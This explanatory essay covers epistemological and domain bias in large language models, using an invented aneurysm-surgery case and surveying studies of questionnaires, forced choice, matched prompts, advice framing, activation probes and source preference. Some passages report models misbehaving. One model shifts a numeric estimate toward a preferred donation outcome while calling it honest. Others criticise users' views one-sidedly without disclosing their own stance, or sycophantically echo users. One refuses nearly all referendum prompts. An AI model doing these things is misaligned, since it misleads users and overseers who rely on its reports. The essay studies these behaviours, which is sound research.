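# Built-in assumptions about knowledge, medicine, law and policy in the answers of large language models

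## What does it mean for a model's answer to be biased about knowledge or a field?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of writing to produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and people now ask them questions they once asked a doctor, a lawyer or a well-read friend. Many of these questions have a correct answer, but others have no neutral one, such as which of two conflicting sources to believe, how strictly to read a rule, or whether a tax is a good idea. Any answer to those rests on assumptions that the question didn't supply. When the assumptions consistently lean the same way, the model is biased, though this differs from the prejudice about race or sex that the word usually brings to mind.

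Suppose a woman's 81-year-old father has an aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery that may burst. A surgeon has offered to repair it, but the operation has a one-in-twenty chance of killing him. She asks a chatbot whether he should have the operation.

These facts alone don't settle whether the father should have the operation. Someone has to decide which evidence counts among trials of mostly younger patients, this surgeon's own record, and the father's sense of how his body is holding up. They also have to decide which to give more weight if the surgeon, the published guideline and the family doctor disagree. The operation may be the better choice if the aim is to maximize his expected years of life, but it may not be if he dreads months of recovery more than a sudden death. Declining to advise ("ask your doctor") doesn't avoid assumptions either, because it leaves the decision to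 people who have their own.

More evidence would not remove all of these assumptions. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) takes from philosophy the example "people are generally trustworthy". To prove it, one would have to show that visible signs of trustworthiness are a reliable guide to actual trustworthiness, which is the point in question. The daughter who believes the surgeon's figures has already assumed something of the kind. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, describes biases as assumptions that settle what the evidence leaves open and are not themselves drawn from the evidence. Her example is a flat picture of shaded circles, which looks like bumps and hollows because the visual system assumes that light comes from above, as it usually does. A bias in her sense can be useful, even indispensable, so a model's answer is not at fault merely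 for containing assumptions. A criticism of the answer has to identify which assumptions are the problem and what standard they depart from.

### How an assistant is made

Developers first pretrain a model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), training it to predict each token from the ones before it. Most of the text comes from the web. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, reports that web pages from the archive Common Crawl make up 85.3 percent of Dolma, a three-trillion-token collection that its makers released in full. San Martín (2025), in *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work*, cites a Common Crawl release whose content was 42 percent English and about 6.5 percent Russian, the next most common language. A model's output tends to repeat the patterns that are common in its training text.

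Pretraining yields a base model, which does little except continue text. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

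Those later stages make up post-training. Developers first train the base model on example answers, so that it learns to reply to a question rather than continue it. People then compare several answers to the same question and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as people would. The assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some developers skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly, and many add a stage that rewards answers a program can check, as in mathematics. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for what developers want. If the people comparing answers like a confident tone, or a cautious one, the assistant can pick up that tone whether or not it suits the case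 of an 81-year-old with an aneurysm.

Developers can make several assistants from one base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the Olmo 3 models branch from a shared base into one version for following instructions and another for long reasoning. Anyone studying bias who has both a base model and its finished version can look for differences between them. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this for six base models. For three of them, the developers also released the model after each intermediate stage.

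The company that offers the assistant can then add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. These might tell the model to keep its replies short, or to refer users with medical questions to a doctor. A system prompt doesn't change the trained model, but it can change the answers a good deal, and the daughter will probably never see it.

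### Epistemological bias and domain bias

Epistemological bias is a systematic tilt in what a model treats as knowledge, evidence, expertise or a legitimate way of knowing. For example, a model has this bias if it discounts what patients report about their own bodies whenever a clinical measurement points the other way, whatever the patient or complaint. Domain bias is a systematic tilt in how a model answers within one field, such as medicine, law or public policy, where informed people differ or where its answers err in one direction. A model that consistently favours operating over waiting has a domain bias. An epistemological bias can contribute to a domain bias. A model that ranks published trials above every other kind of evidence, for instance, will tend to favour treatments backed by trials.

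Bias about knowledge and bias about a field both differ from prejudice against social groups. San Martín makes much the same distinction between "epistemic bias", meaning distortions in how a model represents and organises knowledge, and "social bias", meaning stereotyped or discriminatory views of groups. If a model recommends surgery to men and waiting to women with identical scans, it shows social bias. If it recommends surgery too readily to everybody, it is still biased, even though it treats no group worse than another. The two kinds overlap in practice, as San Martín says of all the kinds of bias he lists. A model that ignores a community's medical knowledge will often serve its members badly too.

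Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, defines objectionable bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. In one of his examples, a basketball referee who penalises the attacker or the defender at random for the same collision is incompetent but unbiased. A model's answers also vary by chance, because the software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce "operate" on one run and "wait" on the next. Bias therefore shows only in the average over many runs and many cases.

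Factual errors also show bias only when they lean in one direction. A model that once gives the wrong death rate for an operation has made a mistake, and a model whose death rates are sometimes too high and sometimes too low is inaccurate. A model whose errors nearly always make surgery look safer than it is has a domain bias.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Bias* argues that a systematic mistake isn't always a bias. Its examples are a person who always botches long division in the same way and a referee who wrongly penalises the attacker every time, whichever team has the ball. The long division example is convincing, but the referee seems less clear. Although he favours neither team, he does favour defenders over attackers, and a team that relies on attacking could fairly complain. So anyone who calls an answer biased has to specify which alternatives it treats unequally,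 such as surgery and waiting, or measurement and testimony.

### Four baselines

A claim of bias also has to specify a standard. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use "bias" in an old, neutral sense to mean any deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. They imagine a self-driving car trained only on data from Pittsburgh. It may be unbiased relative to Pittsburgh traffic, but it is biased relative to traffic across the United States, where its makers intend to sell it. For language models, the standard, or baseline, is usually one of four: verified fact, expert opinion, the views of a population, or equal treatment of opposing sides.

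Researchers test a model against verified fact, which looks like the firmest of these standards, by comparing its claims with reference answers and counting the errors. The result depends on which questions someone chose to include. Kraft (2025), in *On Knowledge in AI*, reports a study of 30 of the most popular tests of question answering and reading comprehension. All but one were in English, and several leaned towards male, Christian and Western subjects. A model can therefore score well on such tests even if it does badly on the subjects they leave out.

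When researchers use expert opinion as the baseline, they compare the model's answers with those of surgeons, judges or economists. This works well if the experts agree, but if they don't, the result can depend on which experts the researchers choose. Using a population's views as the baseline raises a similar problem, because researchers have to choose between populations such as the public of one country, the public of the world and patients over 75. A majority of any of these populations can also be wrong about a matter of fact.

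Equal treatment sidesteps the question of who is right and asks whether the model handles opposing sides alike. There is more than one way to make that precise. The grading instructions in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) place each answer on a five-point scale between a left-wing sample answer and a right-wing one, and "balanced" is the point midway. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a study in which models graded encyclopedia articles for neutrality, uses a definition with eight requirements instead, among them covering significant viewpoints in proportion, keeping facts apart from opinions and not exaggerating fringe views. The two can come apart. A midpoint shifts as soon as someone picks a more extreme sample answer, while proportion calls for a prior judgement about how significant each view is. (The wording of the definition turned out to matter less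 than one might expect. When the researchers deleted it and had the models grade 100 pairs of articles again, 86 percent of the grades stayed exactly the same.)

An evaluator may also reasonably use different baselines for different questions. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) and *NewsBench* (2026) both sort questions by type before judging the answers. In *NewsBench*, a good answer corrects a false premise, treats a "should" question evenly, and argues one side faithfully if the user asked for that. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* treats neutrality as a property of the question and answer together. An even-handed reply to a factual question such as "is an aneurysm a bulge in an artery?" would be a bad reply.

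In an invented example of how far the baselines can diverge, a researcher writes 100 cases like the father's and puts each to a model many times. In 80 of them, the model's usual answer is to operate.

| Baseline | What the researcher finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verified fact | Every risk figure in the answers is correct | No bias |
| Expert opinion | A panel of vascular surgeons would operate in the same 80 cases | No bias |
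| Views of a population | Most people over 75 would accept the operation in only 45 of the cases | A lean of 35 cases towards surgery |
| Equal treatment of sides | The answers give three paragraphs to operating and one sentence to waiting | A lean towards surgery |

The answers are identical in all four rows. A patients' association would find plenty to fix in them, even if a hospital that wants software to match its surgeons would find nothing. Replacing the surgeons with a panel of geriatricians might have changed the second row as well. People disagree about which baseline should be used, and measurement can't settle that dispute.

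### Can something without beliefs be biased?

One objection to saying that a model "treats" something as knowledge is that a model doesn't treat anything as anything. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue this at length in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software draws one token and repeats the process. They describe this as a walk on a graph, where the points are tokens and the links are the learned probabilities. A conclusion is merely the point where the walk ends. Nothing in the walk marks a continuation as true, since true and false sentences are drawn from the same distribution.

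Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that human judgement differs from a model's at seven points: grounding in perception, parsing a situation, lived experience, motivation, causal reasoning, monitoring one's own uncertainty, and values. A surgeon who advises an operation has seen patients die, has some idea of what causes what, can hold back when unsure and must answer for the result, whereas a model that outputs the same advice has completed a pattern. They call the resulting condition "Epistemia", in which plausible wording replaces evaluation and readers feel they know something without having done the work of judging it.

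They cite weaknesses in detecting sarcasm and in reasoning about unfamiliar causes, but this evidence comes from studies of earlier models and is a poor guide to models of late 2026. Their main claim doesn't depend on error rates, though, because they hold that Epistemia persists even when every answer is accurate.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it. They say it compares a person who has instruments, colleagues and institutions with a model without its system prompt, search tools and users. People also misjudge their own certainty and mistake correlations for causes, and knowledge is often reliable because they catch these errors through written records, review and replication. Astronomers depend on telescopes even though telescopes don't perceive anything. Cabitza and Colombo would therefore evaluate the whole practice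 in which people prompt a model, check its text and act on it.

The definition of bias doesn't depend on settling this argument. People call coins and dice biased even though they have no beliefs. Johnson makes the point with three evaluators who each turn down Mary, an applicant to study mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Ms. O sincerely professes equality but finds Mary less suitable, for reasons she couldn't defend. MatGPT is a program that compares applicants with past students who succeeded, most of them men. The first rejection rests on a belief, the second on an unconscious association and the third on a similarity score, yet all three evaluators get from "woman" to "unsuitable". An investigator who looked only for beliefs would catch Mr. T and miss the others. *Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2025) challenges the related claim that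 algorithms themselves cannot be biased, and traces how a merely statistical bias can become morally important. Even Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that training on human feedback teaches a model "to behave as if it held certain preferences", which is enough for the definition.

"Treats as knowledge" is therefore shorthand for a pattern in behaviour. A researcher can attribute the same medical claim first to a hospital and then to a patient, and record whether the model's answers change. This requires no view about the model's inner life, but behaviour alone doesn't reveal a cause. Two models may favour surgery to the same degree for different reasons, so a remedy for one could fail on the other.

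Researchers have proposed three sources of this bias. The training text may already contain it, because some views and kinds of evidence appear far more often than others. The training objectives may add it, if example answers and reward scores favour certain positions or ways of answering. The context in which the model is used may also bring it out, since a system prompt, a task or a user's wording can change what the same model answers.

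## How can a model's built-in positions be measured?

Researchers mainly use four instruments to measure a model's positions: opinion questionnaires, forced choices between two options, matched prompts from opposing sides, and requests for advice from a user who already leans one way. These can give different results for the same model. A model's direct answer about whether it favours surgery or waiting may be a poor measure of its leaning, because it can answer evenly and still favour one of them when advising the patient's daughter. It can also pick a side when a test requires one and show no such leaning elsewhere.

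### Questionnaires

The first large tests used questions from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to nine models of the time. They recorded the probability each model assigned to each answer letter as the next token, rather than having it write a reply. If a model gave 60 percent to A and 40 percent to B, they treated it like a population in which 60 percent of people choose A. They then compared these results with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Their measure took account of the order of the options, so if the public said "a great deal", a model that answered "a fair amount" counted as closer than one that answered "not at all".

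On most topics, those models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change. Models trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, educated and wealthy Americans, and one of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent. The great advantage of a poll is that it supplies both the questions and a baseline, the views of a population. But Santurkar and colleagues called their test a probe rather than a benchmark, because matching American opinion isn't clearly desirable.

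People rarely put survey questions to a chatbot, however, and its answers to them may not carry over to what people do ask. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies that used it had instructed the models to pick an option. Without that instruction, even the most compliant model gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the propositions. Small changes of wording could also reverse an answer. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when asked for its "view". When the researchers asked two models for blog posts and opinion pieces instead, the models' positions reversed on about one proposition in three, always from agreement to disagreement. That one-way pattern suggests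 that the format partly explains the reversals. The models are long obsolete, but the researchers' advice still holds. They recommend making claims about how a model answers a particular kind of request, rather than generalising to its politics.

### The same models on a questionnaire and a ballot

Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, tested whether models' answers to a policy questionnaire predict how they vote on real proposals. Candidates for the Swiss parliament fill in Smartvote, a policy questionnaire that matches voters with politicians. Barmettler put its questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council. Swiss citizens also vote on proposals several times a year, after receiving an official booklet. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the booklets for 48 national votes held between March 2021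 and March 2026 and told them to answer yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time in the main condition, which left eight models.

On the Smartvote questionnaire, all 66 models landed in the centre-left, and agreement generally fell from the left-wing parties to the right-wing ones. On the referendums, the eight models mostly agreed best with the centre. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 points more than with Die Mitte, a centrist party, on the questionnaire, but they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referendums. A model's place on the questionnaire also didn't predict which parties it agreed with on the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a modest link.

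Grok 4.20 is the clearest example of how the bias found in a model depends on the test used. It voted yes on 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91 percent of those where yes was the progressive answer and 94 percent of those where yes was the conservative one. This is a bias towards the status quo, which a left–right scale can't represent. The language used could also change a model's answers. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98 percent of the votes, but Mistral Large did so on only half.

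Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models endorse progressive principles but become less supportive when a proposal has drawbacks. This may be right, but the comparison doesn't cleanly separate abstract principles from concrete proposals. A Smartvote question about a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is fairly concrete. The Smartvote prompts also included arguments for and against, while the main referendum prompts had only a short summary.

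A bigger worry is that the models may have read how the votes turned out, and GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 47 of 48. Barmettler argues that remembering the results couldn't produce the shift to the centre. I think it could, because a model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that usually win, and in Switzerland those tend to be in the centre.

 

Two models did only slightly to moderately worse on votes held after their release. This is some evidence against memory as the explanation for their performance, but each model was tested on just eight such votes.

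### Forced choice

Assistants often decline to take sides, so their free replies may show only caution. A forced choice makes the model pick one of two options, but this can create the position it records. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) examined that risk in *Mind the Gap* by giving 24 models two more answers, "equal preference" and "depends". When the models compared abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, they chose one of these neutral answers between 48 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, whereas a forced choice would have recorded a preference every time.

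Forced choices still carry some information about a model's values. Mahajan and colleagues also compared each model's abstract ranking of values with the values it favored when forced to choose in concrete dilemmas. When they counted only the abstract preferences that the model had given without being forced, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation largely disappeared when the dilemmas also offered neutral answers, because many models then made few choices that could be compared.

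A model may also respond to an option's label and ignore its content. Researchers usually guard against this by presenting each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) argue in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that this can make a preference for a label look like balanced judgement. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs with the options in one order and in all 20 with them reversed, which averages to exactly 50 percent for each option.

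Won and colleagues measure commitment on an index from 0, where the model's answers to every dilemma split evenly, to 1, where it always picks the same option in each dilemma. Opus scored 0.34 through Anthropic's command-line program and 0.66 through a direct connection to the model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 0.06 to 0.63 when it could reason before answering. A low score is therefore hard to interpret until the researcher checks how often the model chose the same letter when the options were swapped. Disagreements in direction are more reliable evidence, because a model stuck on one letter averages out to the middle and can't land clearly on the opposite side from another model.

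In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave survey questions to three base models, which picked the first option at least 94.9 percent of the time. Base models haven't learned to answer by giving an option's number, so these answers don't measure their values. This makes it hard to compare a model's values before and after post-training.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided this problem with the numbered format by presenting each question as an interview. The base model continued the text as the participant, and another model then sorted the replies into the survey's categories. On 59 questions about economics, three base models came closer to the real spread of American opinion than their post-trained versions did, which the numbered format had hidden.

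Researchers still disagree about how fixed answer options affect the results. *GYROval* (2026) cites one study in which models' choices became almost random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options, another in which cultural leanings grew stronger without fixed options, and a third that found little difference between the formats.

### Matched prompts

A researcher using matched prompts makes the same request on behalf of each side and compares the help the model gives. For example, *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* pairs subjects such as Obama and Reagan and compares the tone and helpfulness of the replies. Developers run such tests on their own models.

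Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write for and against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. An AI judge graded 12,318 pairs and found 14.5 percent of them uneven. In some of these, the model argued one side as requested but, when asked for the other, listed the arguments and then rebutted each one. The researchers also measured where each model's "neutral" articles fell between its own two sides. A single reply proved a poor guide to a model's position, because 88 percent of the variation in this measure was between differently worded prompts given to the same model in the same language on the same topic.

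Matched prompts show whether a model helps one side more than the other, which matters to anyone who wants a speech or an essay. They don't show which side the model would favour when it isn't assigned one, because a model can argue both sides equally well whether or not it favours one.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, instead vary a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. They ask how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and add that the user will donate to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it falls on the other. In one run, where the good donation required an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its figure in steps to 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. Since the number of spots doesn't depend on the donation,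 a consistent gap between answers to the two versions is a bias, whatever one thinks of the cause. The absence of a gap is harder to interpret, because the model may not favour either outcome.

### Advice to a user who leans one way

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, combine a forced choice with a test of what the model then tells a user who disagrees. They assembled 220 questions that they consider to have no correct answer: 50 each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software choices, and 20 on how far to trust AI. Each question has two opposing one-sentence answers. Six models met every question in four framings:

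- In the forced choice, the model has to come down on one side. Its answers over six runs establish its own position.
- In advocacy, the user asks for the strongest argument for one side.
- In the hypothetical, the user has been asked the question, leans towards one side and wants help thinking it through.
- In advice, the user wants the same help but faces the decision personally. The plane has just landed, for example, and the user is deciding whether to stand up.

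Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4 according to which side it supported and how strongly. Pradhan and colleagues then set the signs so that a positive score always favours the side that the model picked in the forced choice. Every question yields a pair of scores: *a* when the user's prompt favours the model's side, and *b* when it favours the other side. From these they calculate two quantities:

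*m* = (*a* + *b*) / 2

*d* = (*a* − *b*) / 2

Own influence (*m*) measures how far the replies favour the model's side whatever the user says. Ask influence (*d*) measures how far they follow the user. Suppose a model picks waiting over surgery, and its advice scores +3 when the daughter leans towards waiting and −1 when she leans towards surgery. The midpoint is one point on the model's side, so *m* = 1, and the advice moves two points from there in her direction, so *d* = 2. A model that always backed her fully would have *m* = 0 and *d* = 4, while one that always backed its own side fully would have *m* = 4 and *d* = 0. A model that never favoured either side would score 0 on both.

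In the advocacy framing, all six models argued whichever side the user requested. The average *d* was 3.87 out of a possible 4, and *m* was close to zero. Their behaviour diverged when the user asked for help thinking a question through, as the results for public policy in the hypothetical framing show:

| Model | Own influence (*m*) | Ask influence (*d*) | Strength of forced choice (0 to 4) | Replies with no verdict |
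|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3.37 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 2.84 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 2.69 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 2.76 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 1.96 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 3.03 | 88% |

Ministral, Qwen and GPT mostly backed what the user already thought. Grok often overrode the user. All six of its replies on cancelling student debt opened with "No", whichever way the user leaned. Sonnet and Muse usually reached no verdict. Of the five domains, the models pushed their own side least on public policy, and every model pushed more than four times as hard on moral dilemmas. When the decision was the user's own, *d* fell by about another half point on average, while *m* stayed about the same.

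Sonnet and Muse behave almost identically as advisers, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals strong positions and that Sonnet has few. The conclusion about Muse depends heavily on the forced choice, because Muse's *m* on policy is indistinguishable from zero. Muse may have positions that its advice doesn't show, or it may produce them only because the test requires a choice.

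For the other five models, the results are some evidence against the objection that forced choices are artefacts. If the picks were arbitrary, they would be unrelated to the advice and *m* would average near zero. On public policy, *m* is small but reliably above zero for all five. Across all domains, replies in the hypothetical framing criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 percent of the time when the user leaned against the model's side, and 16 percent when the user leaned with it.

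But a positive *m* doesn't have to come from an opinion. Some of the "contested" questions have a fairly clear answer, such as whether to stand in the aisle while the plane is still taxiing, or whether an executive should use plans secretly obtained from a competitor. A model that steers everyone the same way on these questions may just be giving good advice.

Pradhan and colleagues also checked whether the models disclosed a view of their own. In the hypothetical framing, 85 percent of the replies that criticised the user's position one-sidedly did not disclose one. Sonnet disclosed a view in 42 percent of such replies and Muse in none. The 85 percent covers two different kinds of reply. Some of Sonnet's replies offer to "pressure-test" the user's idea and then criticise it one-sidedly, which a user could easily miss. Grok's flat "No" makes the disagreement obvious, but it also counts as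 undisclosed because Grok doesn't present it as an opinion.

### Looking inside the model

Ministral, Muse and Qwen, three of the six models, are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and examine their activations, the numbers that each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. Pradhan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell from the activations whether the side in the prompt matched the side that the model picks in a forced choice. They tested the probe on questions that weren't in its training data. For Ministral on public policy, it was right 88 percent of the time, against a baseline of 53 percent, even though Ministral's replies follow the user almost completely. The activations therefore contained information about the model's own pick that hardly showed in its replies.

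A probe can't show that the model uses this information, so the researchers also altered the activations. They calculated the average difference between the activations when the prompt matched the model's side and when it didn't. They then pushed the activations along that direction, against the model's side, while it processed the prompt and wrote its reply. In the hypothetical framing, Qwen's average score went from +1.29 to −1.76. Ministral's replies also reversed, but Muse's barely moved. A push of the same size in a random direction had little effect. In advocacy, the original push changed almost nothing, and the models still argued the side the user had requested. This suggests that the activations carry the model's position in both framings, but that position affects the reply mainly when the user wants help deciding.

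The evidence has some weaknesses. At full strength, the push garbled about half of Ministral's replies, although a push half as strong moved them the same way and left nearly all of them readable. Deleting the direction made no difference, which is surprising if the replies depend on it. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the model stores the information in more than one place. They also acknowledge that the probe may partly detect something broader, such as the general character that post-training gives an assistant. They could not run these tests on GPT, Grok or Sonnet because those models' parameters are not public.

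### Can AI judges be trusted?

Studies of free-text replies usually use other models to grade them, and these graders may be biased too. The two judges in *Advising or Convincing?* agreed almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.98, but nobody compared their scores with human ratings. Judges that agree can still share an error. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges with different political leanings, and their scores were close. Yet on average they scored a deliberately balanced reply 15.5 points to the left, on a scale where an openly left-wing reply scored about 50 and an openly right-wing one about −62.

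An off-centre zero like this distorts *m* more than *d*. In the surgery example, the scores were +3 and −1. If the judges scored both replies one point too far towards the model's side, the correct scores would be +2 and −2. Ask influence would still be 2, but own influence would be 0 instead of 1. Over many questions, such errors cancel out only if the judges' lean is unrelated to the model's. The near-zero *m* in advocacy doesn't rule out this problem, because scores there are close to the ends of the scale and have little room to shift.

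Amayuelas and colleagues had three judges grade the same pairs of articles. One judge rated 85.9 percent of the pairs even-handed, and another rated 97.2 percent even-handed. Cohere's model Command A, one of the three judges, rated its own articles 12.9 points more even-handed than the other two did. All three still found the unevenness concentrated in the same topics and in the same direction, so the pattern is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

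Comparisons with human raters give similar results. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average scores of AI judges and those of three human raters on 100 replies. The replies came from the condition where the AI judges disagreed most. With a correlation of that size, the AI judges' scores show the general direction of a set of replies but can easily be wrong about an individual one.

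## Whose word does a model accept as knowledge?

A chatbot that searches the web will often find sources that disagree. Suppose it looks up the operation for the woman whose father has an aneurysm. A health ministry's page gives the risk of death as 2 percent, while a post on a patients' forum gives it as 5 percent for men over 80. The chatbot can't count the deaths itself. It can repeat one figure, report both, or rely on what it learned in training. In each case it needs some rule for how much weight each source deserves.

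A source preference is a tendency to favour information because of who supposedly supplied it. There is nothing wrong with that in itself, since anyone who can't check a claim has to consider where it came from. How far a model should defer depends on how reliable the source is compared with the model. Take a question with two possible answers, where the model is right with probability *m*, the source is right with probability *s*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the source is right is

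*s*(1 − *m*) / [*s*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *s*)]

If the model is right 80 percent of the time and the source 95 percent, the source is right in 83 percent of their disagreements, so the model should adopt the source's answer. If the source is right only 60 percent of the time, it is right in only 27 percent of their disagreements, and the model should keep its own answer.

A preference for authority is therefore sound when it follows the source's reliability on the subject. It becomes a bias when the model gives a source more weight than its record on that subject supports, counts the same evidence twice, or relies on the source's name when the text it was given contains better evidence. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) draws on earlier work to distinguish between misjudging how reliable a source is and judging it correctly but failing to use that judgement. A wrong answer doesn't prove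 either fault. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, because credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer.

### Invented facts from invented sources

Real newspapers and agencies have reputations that a model may have picked up in training. To study types of source without that complication, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) invents both the sources and the facts. It takes tables describing fictional people, buildings, events and so on, and changes one detail in each, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible tables. It then attributes the two tables in each pair to different types of source: a government agency, a newspaper, a named person, or a social media account such as @GrantedMortal7505.

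Schuster and colleagues had thirteen open-weight models choose between the two versions and measured how much adding the sources changed the probability of an answer. If a model gave one birth date a 50 percent probability without sources and 60 percent when a civil registry supplied it, the preference was 10 points. They showed every pair in both orders.

Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Of the 13 models, 11 preferred both institutional sources to both individual ones. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The ranking held when the models could also answer that the question "can't be answered", which most of them rarely did.

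Much of this ranking is reasonable, since a civil registry is a better source for a birth date than a stranger's account. But the researchers matched the government agencies to the type of thing described, so the agency was often the body that would normally record the fact, and this may have widened its lead. Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that members of marginalised groups can be more credible than the official account. They also mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The ranking also has no obvious place for knowledge traditions that seldom reach print.

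Repetition overturned the ranking, which is much harder to defend. When the researchers showed the social media account's table twice, next to one table from the government, every model switched to favouring the account, with an average shift of 30 points. The shift was 34 points when two different accounts each had a table, but only 6 when the researchers named both accounts above a single table. The models were responding mainly to repeated text. This is close to the opposite of what they should do, because a second copy of the same testimony adds no evidence, unlike a second independent witness.

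Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues had more success when they retrained a copy of Gemma 3 4B so that, even when a table appeared twice, it answered as the original model did when the table appeared once. Combined with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original source preference. However, they retrained only one small model, and all 13 models are now old and answered without reasoning first, so the effects may differ in size in current assistants.

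### The same text under different names

Khan, Amani and colleagues (*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, 2026) gave 12 models two versions of a news story or research paper with the same meaning. They attributed each version to a different real outlet or journal and asked which was better. Because the content was equivalent and the order was balanced, a consistent choice had to come from the name. The larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences tended to rank the sources similarly.

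The models' preferred source changed with the subject. When they chose readings for a seminar, they picked the version labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time if the paper was about health, but only 19 percent of the time if it was about computer vision. They chose the electronics chain Best Buy 97 percent of the time for electronics and 51 percent for groceries. A sensible reader would do the same. A medical journal's name is evidence that competent reviewers have examined a drug trial, but it is much weaker evidence about an image-recognition program.

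Other choices were less sensible. For papers on computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, ranked above a conference on machine translation. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time when it was identified by name and 53 percent when it was identified by its X handle, which suggests that the model didn't treat the two as the same source.

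Khan and colleagues also gave the models real coverage of 3,855 news events, with one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices largely followed the names, so a right-leaning article did well under a centrist label. Telling the models not to favour any outlet had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

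A model that keeps choosing left-leaning articles may therefore be responding to the outlet's name rather than the argument. If the favoured outlets make fewer errors, some preference for them is justified and not a bias, but this experiment didn't measure accuracy. Relying on the name is also harder to justify when the model has the article itself to judge.

### When the source outweighs the request

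*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested what users lose when a model prefers certain sources. Tests with identical texts can't show this, because neither choice is worse. The study used 12 search agents, which are models that run searches and choose results for a user. The agents handled 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. Another model, which couldn't see where the results came from, checked which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every result appeared once in every position.

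Every agent favoured some sites and avoided others. All 12 favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, which is also a general retailer. Ten favoured Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia.

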